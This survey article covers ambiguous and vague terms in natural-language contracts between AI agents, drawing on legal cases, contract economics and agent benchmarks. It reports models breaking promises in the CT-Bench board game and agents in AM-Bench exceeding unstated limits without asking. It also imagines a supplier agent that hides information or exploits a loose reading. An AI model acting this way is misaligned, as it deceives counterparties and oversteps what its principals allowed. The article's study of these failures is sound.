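# Ambiguous Terms in Natural-Language Agreements Between AI Agents

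## Agreements between AI agents, in code and in words

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most of today's agents run on a language model, a system that reads and produces text, and people use them to write software, answer customers, buy goods and negotiate prices. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. When agents of two different principals deal with each other, each looks after its own side, so they need some way to rely on each other's promises. For example, if one agrees to deliver goods on Tuesday and the other agrees to pay on Friday, either might do better by breaking the agreement. People deal with this problem through contracts, and researchers have begun to give AI agents contracts too.

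Contracts between AI agents can be formal or in natural language. A formal contract is a rule or program that a machine can apply without interpreting it. A natural-language contract consists of ordinary sentences, which someone must interpret to know what they require. Language-model agents write such sentences easily, but as has long been true in human law, two honest parties can sign and accurately remember the same sentence and still disagree about whether they kept the deal.

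### Contracts as payments

Research on formal contracts usually starts from a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant does better by acting selfishly, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A common example is Cleanup, a game for learning agents. The agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the river, and an agent earns nothing while clearing it. Each agent therefore does better by eating apples and leaving the cleaning to others, but if they all do that, the apples stop growing.

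Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents in games like this agree to transfer reward to each other. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A contract specifies transfers of reward that depend on the state of the game and the agents' actions. The transfers are zero-sum, so whatever one agent receives, the others lose. One agent proposes a contract, and if any other agent vetoes it, the game continues with its original rewards. In Cleanup, a contract can give an agent reward for each piece of waste it clears and take that reward from the others. Cleaning is in the agent's own interest once the transfer exceeds what it gives up by leaving the apples. The others still benefit as long as the extra apples are worth more to them than the reward they transfer.

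A prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in the experiments in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a contract can make cooperation the better choice. Two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0, so defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay *t* to the cooperator. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 3 − *t* and cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields *t* and defecting yields 1. For any *t* above 1, cooperating is better in both cases, so both players cooperate, each gets 2, and the payment is never made.

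A selfish agent that vetoes a proposal gets what it would earn without a contract, so it has reason to accept anything that leaves it slightly better off than that. The proposer keeps the rest of the gain, and so does best by proposing the arrangement with the largest total. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the same work, proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if every agent can observe the full state of the game and the space of possible contracts is rich enough. (A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent would gain by departing on its own, at any point in the game.) It also proves that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. The split may still be unfair, since the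 proposer may take nearly the whole gain.

Language-model agents seem to behave roughly as this theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four social dilemmas. Without an added mechanism, all six defected throughout. The researchers then added repeated play, reputation, contracts, or a mediator to whom players could delegate their choice. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models.

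These contracts depend on two conditions that a game meets automatically. First, the game has a fixed list of states and actions, so clearing a piece of waste is an event in the program, and nobody has to judge whether a description applies to it. Second, a few more lines of the game's code act as the enforcer, registering those events and moving the reward without having to interpret any text. Because the code applies the terms automatically, agents cannot break such a contract. An agent in Cleanup that never cleans receives no payment and pays its share of what the others earn by cleaning.

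These contracts are tidy, but the researchers have to write the payment rule for each game by hand. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, describe agents in this line of work as bargaining only over the parameter of a fixed contract, such as the size of the payment. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) offers a reason to keep contracts this narrow: agreements that mandate actions or behaviour can be harder to specify and enforce than agreements that only move reward. But most of what one business wants from another is behaviour, and much of it, such as writing a clear summary or cleaning data properly, is not an event that any program lists. Agents could cover such behaviour by contracting in ordinary language, the richest medium they have. Haupt and colleagues proved that richer contract spaces lead to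 higher welfare, but their proof does not extend to ordinary language because it assumes an enforcer that does not need to interpret the contract.

### Contracts as sentences

*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) was an early step from contracts written as payment rules to contracts written in sentences. Language-model agents playing the video game Minecraft negotiate a contract in chat, now choosing its form as well as a number in it, and a separate judging step then applies it. The paper's version of Cleanup replaces the apples with giant mushrooms, which regrow only while the river holds fewer than seven blocks of slime. The agents did better with contracts they wrote themselves than with no contract. A contract that gave each agent one task for the whole game did better than one that made them swap tasks regularly. The experiments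 are small, and the researchers call them preliminary.

A transcript from another of their games shows the change. Two agents called Gizmo and Glitch can mine iron and diamonds, which are worth different amounts to each. Gizmo proposes to mine the iron (12 pieces, worth 4 emeralds each to Gizmo), leave Glitch the diamonds (6, worth 5 each to Glitch), and hand over 10 emeralds at the end. They haggle over the transfer, from 10 to 14 to 9, and settle on 11, which leaves Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41. An agent with a formal contract could have negotiated that number, but it could not have written the other term, "Gizmo will mine all the raw iron from the mound". This term could require Gizmo to dig out every piece, bar Glitch from mining the iron, or both. If two pieces remain in the ground when time runs out, Gizmo has broken the contract only if the term required it to mine every piece,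 and the wording alone doesn't settle that.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract as a constraint on everything that happens from signing to the end of the contract, including every delivery, payment and accident. The constraint is a function that returns 1 if this history of events meets the contract and 0 if it does not. Because the function applies to the whole history, it can handle conditional terms. For example, "If a delivery falls short, the next payment shrinks" is met in every history where either no delivery fell short or the next payment shrank. A supplier can plan soundly and still lose goods in transit, so the paper counts a way of acting as compliant if it meets the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε. The experiments set ε at 0.05.

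This definition treats the constraint as fixed by the text, which was more or less true in the experiments. The prompts told the agents to state every price, quantity and payment explicitly, and a separate model then translated each agreement into *C*, with instructions to leave a field blank where a term was missing or ambiguous. The model left no blanks in any of the 159 agreements that the agents reached, though the agents often broke terms that were clear. When agents write more freely, an interpreter has to decide what the words mean to get from ω to *C*, so it is better to include that step in the definition. A natural-language contract is then a text together with an interpreter, which maps the text to a constraint that the course of events either meets or fails.

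The interpreter may be a program, a language model (a judge model), an arbitrator, a court or a vote, and it may interpret the agreement early or late. Wyse and colleagues tried both. In one arrangement, a judge model turns the negotiation into a structured record that code then enforces. In the other, a judge model rereads the whole conversation at every later turn.

Although the definition includes an interpreter, breach is failure to do what the contract requires when read correctly, so an interpreter that misreads the contract can be wrong about whether a breach occurred. The definition only rules out the idea that a contract's sentences take effect automatically, as a payment rule inside a game does.

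### One text, two constraints

In an invented example, a supplier agent promises a buyer agent 10,000 customer records, "deduplicated to a reasonable standard, by end of day Friday", for 1,000 credits. Deduplicating means removing repeated entries for the same customer, and the last few repeats take the most work to find. A strict reading of "reasonable" allows at most 0.5% of the records to be duplicates, while a loose reading allows up to 5%.

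| Reading | Duplicates allowed | Cost to supplier | Worth to buyer | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 700 | 1,500 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Loose | 500 | 400 | 1,050 | 600 | 50 | 650 |

Both agents gain from the sale on either reading, so both can sign without asking which one applies. The price of 1,000 isn't enough to infer the reading with confidence, because both sides gain at any price between 700 and 1,500 on the strict reading and between 400 and 1,050 on the loose one. The strict standard costs the supplier 300 more and is worth 450 more to the buyer, so the strict bargain is worth 150 more in total. Once the price is fixed, though, the supplier gains 300 by working to the loose standard.

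A text is ambiguous when it fits two distinct constraints, *C*₁ and *C*₂. A dispute over meaning arises when the actual course of events meets one and fails the other, so that *C*₁(τ) = 1 and *C*₂(τ) = 0. Say the supplier delivers on Thursday and 180 of the records are duplicates. That meets the loose reading and fails the strict one, so the supplier claims its 1,000 credits and the buyer refuses to pay. With 30 duplicates the file would have met both readings, and with 900 it would have failed both. The wording is equally ambiguous in all three cases, but it causes a dispute only when the number of duplicates is above 50 and no higher than 500. Two agents could therefore trade on the same phrase for months before finding out that they read it differently.

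"Reasonable" is, strictly speaking, vague rather than ambiguous. An ambiguous term has separate readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "landscaping", which can mean reshaping land for its looks or the practical upkeep of what grows there. Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, used ChatGPT to test the word's ordinary meaning, and the paper objects that this assumes one correct answer exists. "End of day Friday" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the close of business or midnight, in the supplier's time zone or the buyer's.

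A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Nobody would call a file with a single duplicate unreasonable, or defend one in which 40% of the records are repeats, but there is no obvious point in between where "reasonable" stops. A vague word therefore fits many possible constraints, one for each place the line might go. The strict and loose readings of the customer-records contract are two of these constraints, so the account of a dispute applies to them unchanged. An interpreter can settle "end of day" by picking one of a few readings, but for "reasonable" it has to draw a line, and nothing in the word makes 1.7% a better place for the line than 1.9%.

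Some cases are hard to classify. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* also gives the example of a park ordinance that bans vehicles, where someone asks whether it bans ambulances. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so the doubt probably comes from the purpose of the ban, even though the question looks like one about the boundary of "vehicle".

A contract has a gap when none of its terms covers the situation that arose. Suppose that on Wednesday 200 customers exercise a legal right to have the supplier delete their data. The supplier promised 10,000 records and now has 9,800, and the contract has no clause on deletions. The function *C* still has to return 1 or 0 for this history. An interpreter who applies the words mechanically will find a breach, and one who thinks that absurd has to supply a term that the agents never wrote. Sajja and colleagues call one version of this problem unanticipated unsatisfiability,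 meaning that no course of action meets the constraint in the state that arose. They distinguish it from under-specification, where several courses of action meet the constraint. Under-specification is often harmless. If the contract does not fix a file format, the supplier can choose any format and still perform the contract. Contracts with either feature count as incomplete.

Mistakes in supplying a missing term can be hard to spot. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), researchers masked one clause in each contract, described the dispute in neutral terms, and asked language models who should win and what the missing clause had provided. In a dispute over bottles, 84 model runs answered the main question correctly. On a follow-up about how much one company could claim, none of the 84 chose the right answer, and 81 chose the same wrong one. Human readers did far better on that question. Several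 copies of a model may therefore agree on a missing term because they share the same expectations about contracts, even if the parties agreed to something else.

Some disputes about performance are about what happened. Suppose the supplier's log shows that the file went out at 23:50 on Friday, the buyer's log shows that it arrived at 00:10 on Saturday, and both agree that it had to arrive by midnight in the buyer's time zone. Better evidence could settle this, such as a signed receipt, a neutral clock or a record that neither side can alter. Suppose instead that both logs show arrival at 20:00 and the buyer objects that the day ended at 17:00. This dispute is about what the words required, so no log can settle it. Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps all raise questions of this second kind.

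A dispute about what a term means can look like a dispute about facts. Suppose the supplier's software counts only identical rows as duplicates and finds 40, while the buyer's software also counts rows that list one customer under two spellings and finds 310. A third count wouldn't settle the dispute, because both counts are accurate and a third would only use one definition or the other. The agents disagree about what "duplicate" means. They would still disagree if both accepted the same complete record of what happened, including every row in the file, which is a fair test of whether a dispute is about meaning.

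## Where double meanings come from and why parties leave them in

The supplier that counted 40 duplicates and the buyer that counted 310 were both using "duplicate" in an ordinary sense, so neither had a reason to ask what the other meant. Courts have seen many contract disputes like this, and the cases show the usual ways a term becomes unclear. Agents built on language models can make terms unclear in all of these ways, and in a few ways specific to them.

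### Words, names, standards and silence

In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), Judge Henry Friendly of the federal court in New York had to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract. Frigaliment, a Swiss importer, had ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from B.N.S., an American seller, which filled the order for the larger size with older stewing birds. Frigaliment argued that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying. Both senses were in everyday use. Friendly considered the negotiations, the habits of the poultry trade, the government's poultry regulations and the price, which was too low for B.N.S. to have made a profit on young birds. He held that the buyer had to prove that the contract used the narrower sense and had not done so.

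A name can also refer to two things. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the parties had agreed on a sale of cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship named Peerless. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton that came on the other. The court ruled for the buyers without giving reasons, and lawyers have mostly taken the case to mean that no contract existed, since each side had agreed to a different ship. Agents could make the same mistake about data. If the supplier keeps a live database and an archived one, both named "customers", a promise of records "from the customers database" could refer to either.

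Some contracts set a vague standard, and others don't address the issue at all. Cohen's *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law* (1998) uses "best efforts" to show how close these two problems are. If a contract has a "best efforts" clause, a court has to work out what it requires. If it has none, the court may have to decide whether to imply such a duty and, if so, what that duty requires. *Frigaliment* raised only the question of what an existing term meant, because everyone agreed that the contract was about chicken.

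*Generative Gap Filling* describes two cases in which a contract did not cover what happened. In *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the people who had hired it could use it, and their contract had no clause on fire. The court treated the hall's continued existence as an unstated condition of both sides' duties. In *Oglebay Norton v. Armco* (1990), a contract tied its price to a published list, the list stopped appearing, and the court had to supply a price.

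### What agents add

An agent interprets a term using its principal's instructions, which the other agent normally cannot see. Suppose the buyer wants the 10,000 customer records to mail one catalogue to each household, and has written this into its agent's prompt. That agent counts two people at the same address as duplicates. The supplier's agent has instructions to remove identical rows. Both agents can agree to "deduplicated" records while faithfully representing their principals, and someone reading the whole negotiation would find nothing wrong with it.

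*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing happening between people. A technical lead tells an engineer to "go learn Torch" before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an older system that the client still runs, but the engineer spends the week learning PyTorch, a newer library. To test how much participants' private goals and assumptions matter, the researchers wrote 300 conversations in which two participants seem to agree but differ on planted points, and asked models to find those points. They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real disagreements and raises few false alarms. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5% when given the conversation and the participants' public roles, and 82.0% when also given their private goals and assumptions. Much of the information the models needed was therefore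 outside the conversation.

Agents may also run on different models, which can read the same words differently. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, give the example of a medical triage system where one model takes "prioritise urgent cases" to mean the worst symptoms and another takes it to mean the least time to spare. They tested five open-weight models from different developers on 6,629 short factual questions. Each model was given a short list and chose the task it thought the message had set: the intended one, a similar but wrong one, or none of these. The share of wrong choices ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron. Part of that difference arose because Nemotron tended to pick the last option, but even when the right answer was first or second, the worst model erred 3.8 times as often as the best. The questions left little room for misreading,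 so the percentages don't carry over to contracts, but differences on messages this plain are a reason to expect models to differ on words like "reasonable".

Long exchanges are another source of double meanings. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the software around an agent often replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. If the agents agreed early on that misspelled names count as duplicates, one agent's summary may keep that point while the other's records only that the data must be "deduplicated". The two agents then work from different versions of the agreement. A judge model that rereads the whole conversation, as in one arrangement Wyse and colleagues tried, can fix this only if someone has kept the full text.

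### Two copies of the same model

Agents running on the same model may still read a term differently. They learned from the same text, so they probably share more readings than two unrelated models do, but the evidence for this is thin and indirect. Yang and colleagues repeated their test five times, and the rate of misreading stayed within 0.07 percentage points. However, they had turned off the randomness in the models' answers, and they did not pair two copies of one model and give them different instructions, as two principals would.

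*Generative Gap Filling* reports that differently trained models kept giving the same answers as one another under varied prompts, and the shared wrong answer in its bottles dispute fits this pattern. Agents that aren't copies of one model may therefore still share readings, at least of conventional commercial terms. This makes a dispute between the agents less likely, but their principals may have meant something else.

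*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues against assuming that agents on the same model understand one another, because understanding depends on how each agent uses its language as well as which language it has. This is an argument and not a measurement, but the catalogue example supports it. Even if the two agents were identical copies, the buyer's would still count households while the supplier's counted rows.

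Successful dealings are also weak evidence of a shared meaning. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents started without a language and learned to coordinate by sending signals. Pairs learned to work together well, although they averaged only about 50% on a score of how far they gave the signals the same meaning. When a third agent joined, groups without shared meanings could not regain good coordination, but groups with shared meanings recovered after a newcomer arrived. In the customer-records sale, the newcomer might be an auditor.

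### Whether models notice or ask

An unclear term does little harm if an agent spots it before signing. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this by planting flaws in real contracts, producing over 7,500 altered documents. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and contradictions, and each came in two versions, one that conflicted with the rest of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. In the simplest test, the model received the original and altered contracts and had to say whether there was a discrepancy. For ambiguities planted in one of the two contract collections, the four models were right between 33% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92% of the flawed contracts, but fewer than half of the contracts it flagged were flawed.

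The study's models (GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini Flash and Llama 3.3) are well behind those of late 2026, and a language model wrote the flaws. Three language-processing researchers, none of them lawyers, checked a quarter of the flaws and approved nearly all of those. The pattern in the explanations will probably last longer than the scores. Judges rated the explanations around 4 out of 5 for clarity but around 2 for completeness, so the fluency of a contract review is little guide to what the reviewer missed.

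Asking a model to list hidden disagreements also works badly. In the test by Liu and colleagues, no model scored above 33.8%. All nine models improved when they instead wrote multiple-choice questions for each participant to answer separately, with GPT-5.4 reaching 49.5%. Different answers to the same question reveal a disagreement, so no one has to judge whether one exists. The researchers also trained a small model to write such questions and tried it on 18 real working meetings. It found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced.

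Before signing, agents could use this method to each choose whether "duplicate" means "identical rows", "same person" or "same household". But it relies on honest answers, and Liu and colleagues intend it for groups who want to understand each other. A supplier that gains from a loose reading might pick whichever answer makes the sale more likely.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents ask when their instructions are unclear, using 48 computer tasks and six unclear versions of each. In three versions, the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent might do had more than one reading. In the other three, that information was missing. In one task, for example, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the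 software that manages what a model sees and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs.

| What was unclear | Asked for clarification | Finished the task | Kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Limits, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
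| Limits, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

With complete instructions, the agents finished 77.0% of tasks and kept to the limits in 98.7% of runs. They asked most often when they didn't know what to produce, and least often when they could proceed but might do the job in a way the user had not allowed. Most contract terms resemble the limits. A supplier that is unsure what "duplicate" means can still run its software and deliver a file, so nothing forces it to ask.

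The bottom row is partly unfair to the agents, since they can't obey a rule they have no way of knowing. The rates also depend heavily on the harness. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of unclear runs, while agents in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found even wider differences between models. They removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 unclear versions, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of its runs on one benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on another. On the first of these benchmarks, the tool raised the share of unclear tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved from 47% to 78%.

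How often an agent asks questions also depends on its principal's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described the user as waiting to help, and 124 on the same tasks when they described a busy executive. Firms that deploy agents to save their staff time will probably write instructions closer to the second kind.

Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording could be worse than leaving information out. A phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the information sometimes prompted a question. Huang and colleagues likewise found that agents asked about missing goals and context more often than about ambiguous ones. The agents in both studies were asking their own user, who wanted them to succeed. Asking the other side of a bargain may be riskier, because it can draw attention to a point that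 the other side would then want to negotiate.

### Why parties leave terms open

Human parties often notice an unclear term and sign anyway. The simplest reason is that clear terms cost money. Suppose the supplier and the buyer are considering a clause on customers who demand deletion of their data. They put the chance of such a demand at 2% and the cost of a dispute over it at 300 credits. Leaving the clause out then costs them 6 credits on average, so a clause that takes 40 credits of a lawyer's time is not worth writing. In general, a clause is worth writing if it costs less than the probability of the event times the loss from having no clause. The judge and economist Richard Posner built this trade-off into a formula for the total cost of a contract.

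Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi, in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), model a contract as a text in which every description of an event or action costs something to write. Parties can reduce this cost by making a duty rigid, so that it stays the same whatever happens, or by leaving discretion, so that the contract does not settle exactly what a party must do. In the customer-records contract, the flat promise of 10,000 records is rigid, and the open file format leaves discretion.

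In *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (2006), Steven Shavell adds the interpreter to this calculation. He defines a method of interpretation as a function that takes the written contract and returns the contract that governs the parties, which is close to the definition of a natural-language contract as a text plus an interpreter. Parties who expect a sensible interpreter can write a shorter contract and leave the rest to interpretation, so they benefit even if they never have a dispute. But this risks what Cohen describes as moral hazard, because parties have less reason to draft with care if courts generously repair careless drafting.

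A vague standard can also be the better term even if a precise one costs nothing to write. Robert Scott and George Triantis's *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) distinguishes costs before signing from the costs of enforcement. Compared with a precise rule, a standard such as "reasonable" shifts costs from the first stage to the second, when an interpreter knows how things turned out.

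In the customer-records sale, nobody knows at signing how messy the supplier's raw data is. Reducing duplicates to 5% may be good work if a third of the records were repeats under misspelled names, but it is sloppy if the data was nearly clean to begin with. An interpreter who knows how messy the data was can set a better standard than a number the agents picked in advance. The argument holds only if the interpreter can find this out at a cost that makes sense for a sale of 1,000 credits.

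Sometimes the parties know that they disagree and sign anyway, hoping the point will never come up. Omri Ben-Shahar, in *"Agreeing to Disagree"* (2004), argues that courts should not treat such a contract as void, or pretend to find an intention the parties never shared. He proposes letting either party enforce the deal, but with the open term filled in the way that most favours the other side, within reason. If the buyer insisted on delivery, for instance, it would have to accept the loose standard for duplicates. *Generative Gap Filling* also makes an exception for this situation, limiting its case for predicting what the parties would have written to contracts where they did not deliberately disagree.

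Albert Choi and George Triantis show in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) that drafting cost cannot be the whole explanation. In corporate acquisitions, the buyer can usually walk away if the target company suffers a "material adverse change" between signing and closing. The phrase stays vague even though the stakes are enormous and the lawyers are excellent. Choi and Triantis argue that the vagueness is useful because litigation over it is expensive. The expense discourages the buyer from alleging a breach on weak grounds, while the possibility of a lawsuit still gives the seller a reason to look after the company. A vague term can also serve only one side. Cohen notes that a party may leave a contract incomplete by withholding information. For example, a supplier that knows how many misspelled names its data contains might avoid discussing what counts as a duplicate.

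### Whether cheap drafting will close the gaps

A language model can draft a clause for a tiny fraction of what a lawyer charges, which should remove some of the gaps in contracts between agents, though not all. If the clause on data deletion costs a tenth of a credit, it is worth writing to avoid an expected loss of 6. Short clarifications can also prevent misreadings. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite messages to make them harder to misread, which cut misreadings from 4.16% to 2.31%. Nearly all of the rewrites kept the original question and added one line stating what the answer should be. A similar line in the customer-records contract, such as "two rows are duplicates if they describe the same person", would have prevented the dispute over 40 and 310.

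But someone has to think of the clause first, and agents seem to be poor at this. Sajja and Zimmermann's agents left no blanks, but they had been told to be explicit. Agents that seldom ask about an unclear limit on their own task are unlikely to raise an unclear term that suits them.

Being able to draft a clause easily doesn't make it easy to agree on. A clause on data deletion has to settle who bears the loss, and every credit it saves the supplier comes from the buyer, so the agents have something new to negotiate. If they might fail to agree, leaving the clause out may still be sensible, for the reason Ben-Shahar describes.

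The number of possible situations also grows much faster than the number of events. Twenty events that may or may not happen give over a million combinations. Cohen's survey finds that incomplete contracts tend to be efficient when many unlikely events could matter and the best response differs from one to the next. A model could write a very long contract to cover them, but the principals could not check it, and each added clause would add words to interpret and could contradict another clause. Cohen points out that even a catch-all clause may need interpreting.

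Language models may make both drafting and interpretation cheaper. In Scott and Triantis's account, parties choose between paying for drafting before they sign and paying for interpretation after a dispute. If a judge model can settle a dispute for a few credits, vague standards also become more attractive. But the saving is real only if the judge model is reliable. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes models that settle on one reading without identifying the others, and a judge model with this problem would be unreliable.

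Leaving a term out of a contract is fairly safe when the parties want the usual one. In *Generative Gap Filling*, models recovered a masked clause from the rest of the contract almost every time when it was commercially normal, but about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. An agent with limited drafting time should therefore spend it on the terms where its principal wants something unusual, which are also the terms that only the principal can tell it about.

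*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, goes further and argues that no amount of drafting could be enough. It compares the reward that a designer gives an AI system to a contract, since neither can list everything that matters. In its example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward does not mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also omits the vase would walk around it, knowing that other people would see smashing it as a failure to do the job properly. On this view, human contracts work because law, custom and shared expectations fill in what the text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to learn and apply these outside norms.

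They discuss a designer and its system, and they don't test their argument by experiment. Contracts between two agents add a difficulty, because the two sides may not share the norms. In *Frigaliment*, the buyer relied on a trade meaning of "chicken", but B.N.S. was new to the poultry business. Judge Friendly therefore required proof that B.N.S. knew this meaning, or that the usage was so widespread that he could presume it knew. The witnesses from the trade disagreed about what the word meant. An agent that buys poultry one day and customer records the next is a newcomer to most of the trades it deals in, although its model may have been trained on a great deal of text about all of them.

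## Fixing meaning in advance by translating the agreement into code

Two agents that can't rely on a shared trade meaning can try to settle what their words require before either of them performs. A model can turn their conversation into a structured rule, which both agents approve and software then applies. The conversation is interpreted only once, while either agent can still object to the result. Alternatively, the agents can keep the conversation itself and have a judge model reread it whenever someone needs to know what it requires. By then, an agent may already have spent money relying on a different reading.

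### A board game with breakable promises

Wyse and colleagues built a test, CT-Bench, to compare the two arrangements. It adapts Colored Trails, a board game that researchers have used since 2004 to study bargaining. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a square uses one chip of that square's colour. Seven squares are red, seven are blue and the two corners are green. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. The maximum joint score is 140.

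The researchers generated all 3,432 ways of colouring such a board and used 80 of them. On the 20 independent boards, each player can finish with its own chips. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version of the game, a player can promise to spend its own chips on some of the other player's future moves, then decide at each of those moves whether to keep the promise. Breaking it saves a chip worth 5 points, so a player that no longer needs help has an incentive to do so. Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models) were told to be selfish, and each played against a copy of itself. Without a contract, they broke 32% of their promises on average, with rates from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

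In games with contracts, the players have up to eight turns of conversation before the first move. Under Programmatic Trading, they agree which squares each will supply the chips for. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, writes the agreement as a list of squares, each with a giver, a receiver and a chip colour. The contract takes effect only if both players accept the list. When the receiver moves onto a listed square, the software takes the chip from the giver. If the giver has run out of that colour, it scores zero.

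Natural Language Trading starts with the same negotiation, but the judge model reads the whole conversation each time a player tries to move and decides whether the agreement covers that move, instead of writing a list. If the agreement covers it, the software transfers the chip as before. Under Programmatic Points, the players instead promise each other up to 20 of the points they earn by finishing, which is similar to the reward transfers in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*.

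The table below shows averages over the six models. Software carries out the contracts, so the broken promises are ones players made outside them. The last column covers only asymmetric boards.

| Contract | Joint score, share of maximum | Both players finished | Promises broken | Both beat their score from playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Programmatic Points | 78% | 62% | 30% | 10% |
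| Programmatic Trading | 89% | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Natural Language Trading | 75% | 57% | 33% | 9% |

Programmatic Trading did best overall. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 79% of games with it, compared with 61% without a contract and 46% with Natural Language Trading. On asymmetric boards, it raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The form of the contract also affected the terms players agreed to. On asymmetric boards, players divided the squares equally in 49% of cases with Programmatic Trading, while 39% of cases with Programmatic Points ended in a deal that gave points to only one player.

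Wyse and colleagues attribute none of the poor result for Natural Language Trading to unclear wording by the players. Under both trading contracts, players agreed to cover about 2.6 squares per game. On mutually dependent boards they need four chips from each other in total, so most pairs had to arrange more help during play. Players with a list proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game, compared with 1.4 for players with only the conversation. When a player declined to trade, its written reasoning cited the contract in 74% of cases with the list and in 94% with the conversation. The players seem to have assumed that the contract already gave them what they needed. A list may make it easier to see what is missing, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

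The researchers checked 1,155 moves that the judge model approved and found three errors (0.26%). Each time, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one that the contract mentioned. Because they checked only approvals, this figure excludes any covered moves that the judge wrongly refused. Such refusals were probably rare, since in a second version of the game players made almost the same number of moves under both trading contracts (2.58 and 2.60 per game). The judge's task was also easy. Players had to name squares by their coordinates and chips by their colour, so the judge only had to find a square in a conversation, and never had to decide what counted as "reasonable".

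In that second version, players swap chips on the spot, so there are no promises to break. Natural Language Trading fell even further behind there, reaching 64% of the maximum joint score on mutually dependent boards, compared with 93% with no contract.

Contracts helped most against an unreliable partner. Wyse and colleagues also paired different models in 320 games on the mutually dependent boards. GPT-4.1, playing Red against Qwen-3-30B, which kept none of its 31 promises, scored an average of 0 with no contract, 22.8 with Natural Language Trading and 54.0 with Programmatic Trading. Against Haiku 4.5, which kept all 41 of its promises, GPT-4.1 scored 69.5 with no contract and 60.0 with Programmatic Trading.

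These are small games between two players who can see the whole board. Except in the paired games, every model faced its own copy. All six models date from 2025. One judge model did all the judging, so its low error rate may not hold for other judge models. Most models played each board only once under each contract. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but the share of Natural Language Trading games in which both players finished changed by ten percentage points, more than for any other contract type.

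The earlier Minecraft experiments in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* fall between the two arrangements. The agents, Gizmo and Glitch, agreed on numbered English clauses and used feedback from a judge model to revise their plans, so an agent could learn how the judge read a clause in time to change course. In the mining game, both contracts shown in the paper led to the best joint result, with each agent taking the ore it valued more. The clauses were also fairly concrete, since they dealt with ore and emeralds.

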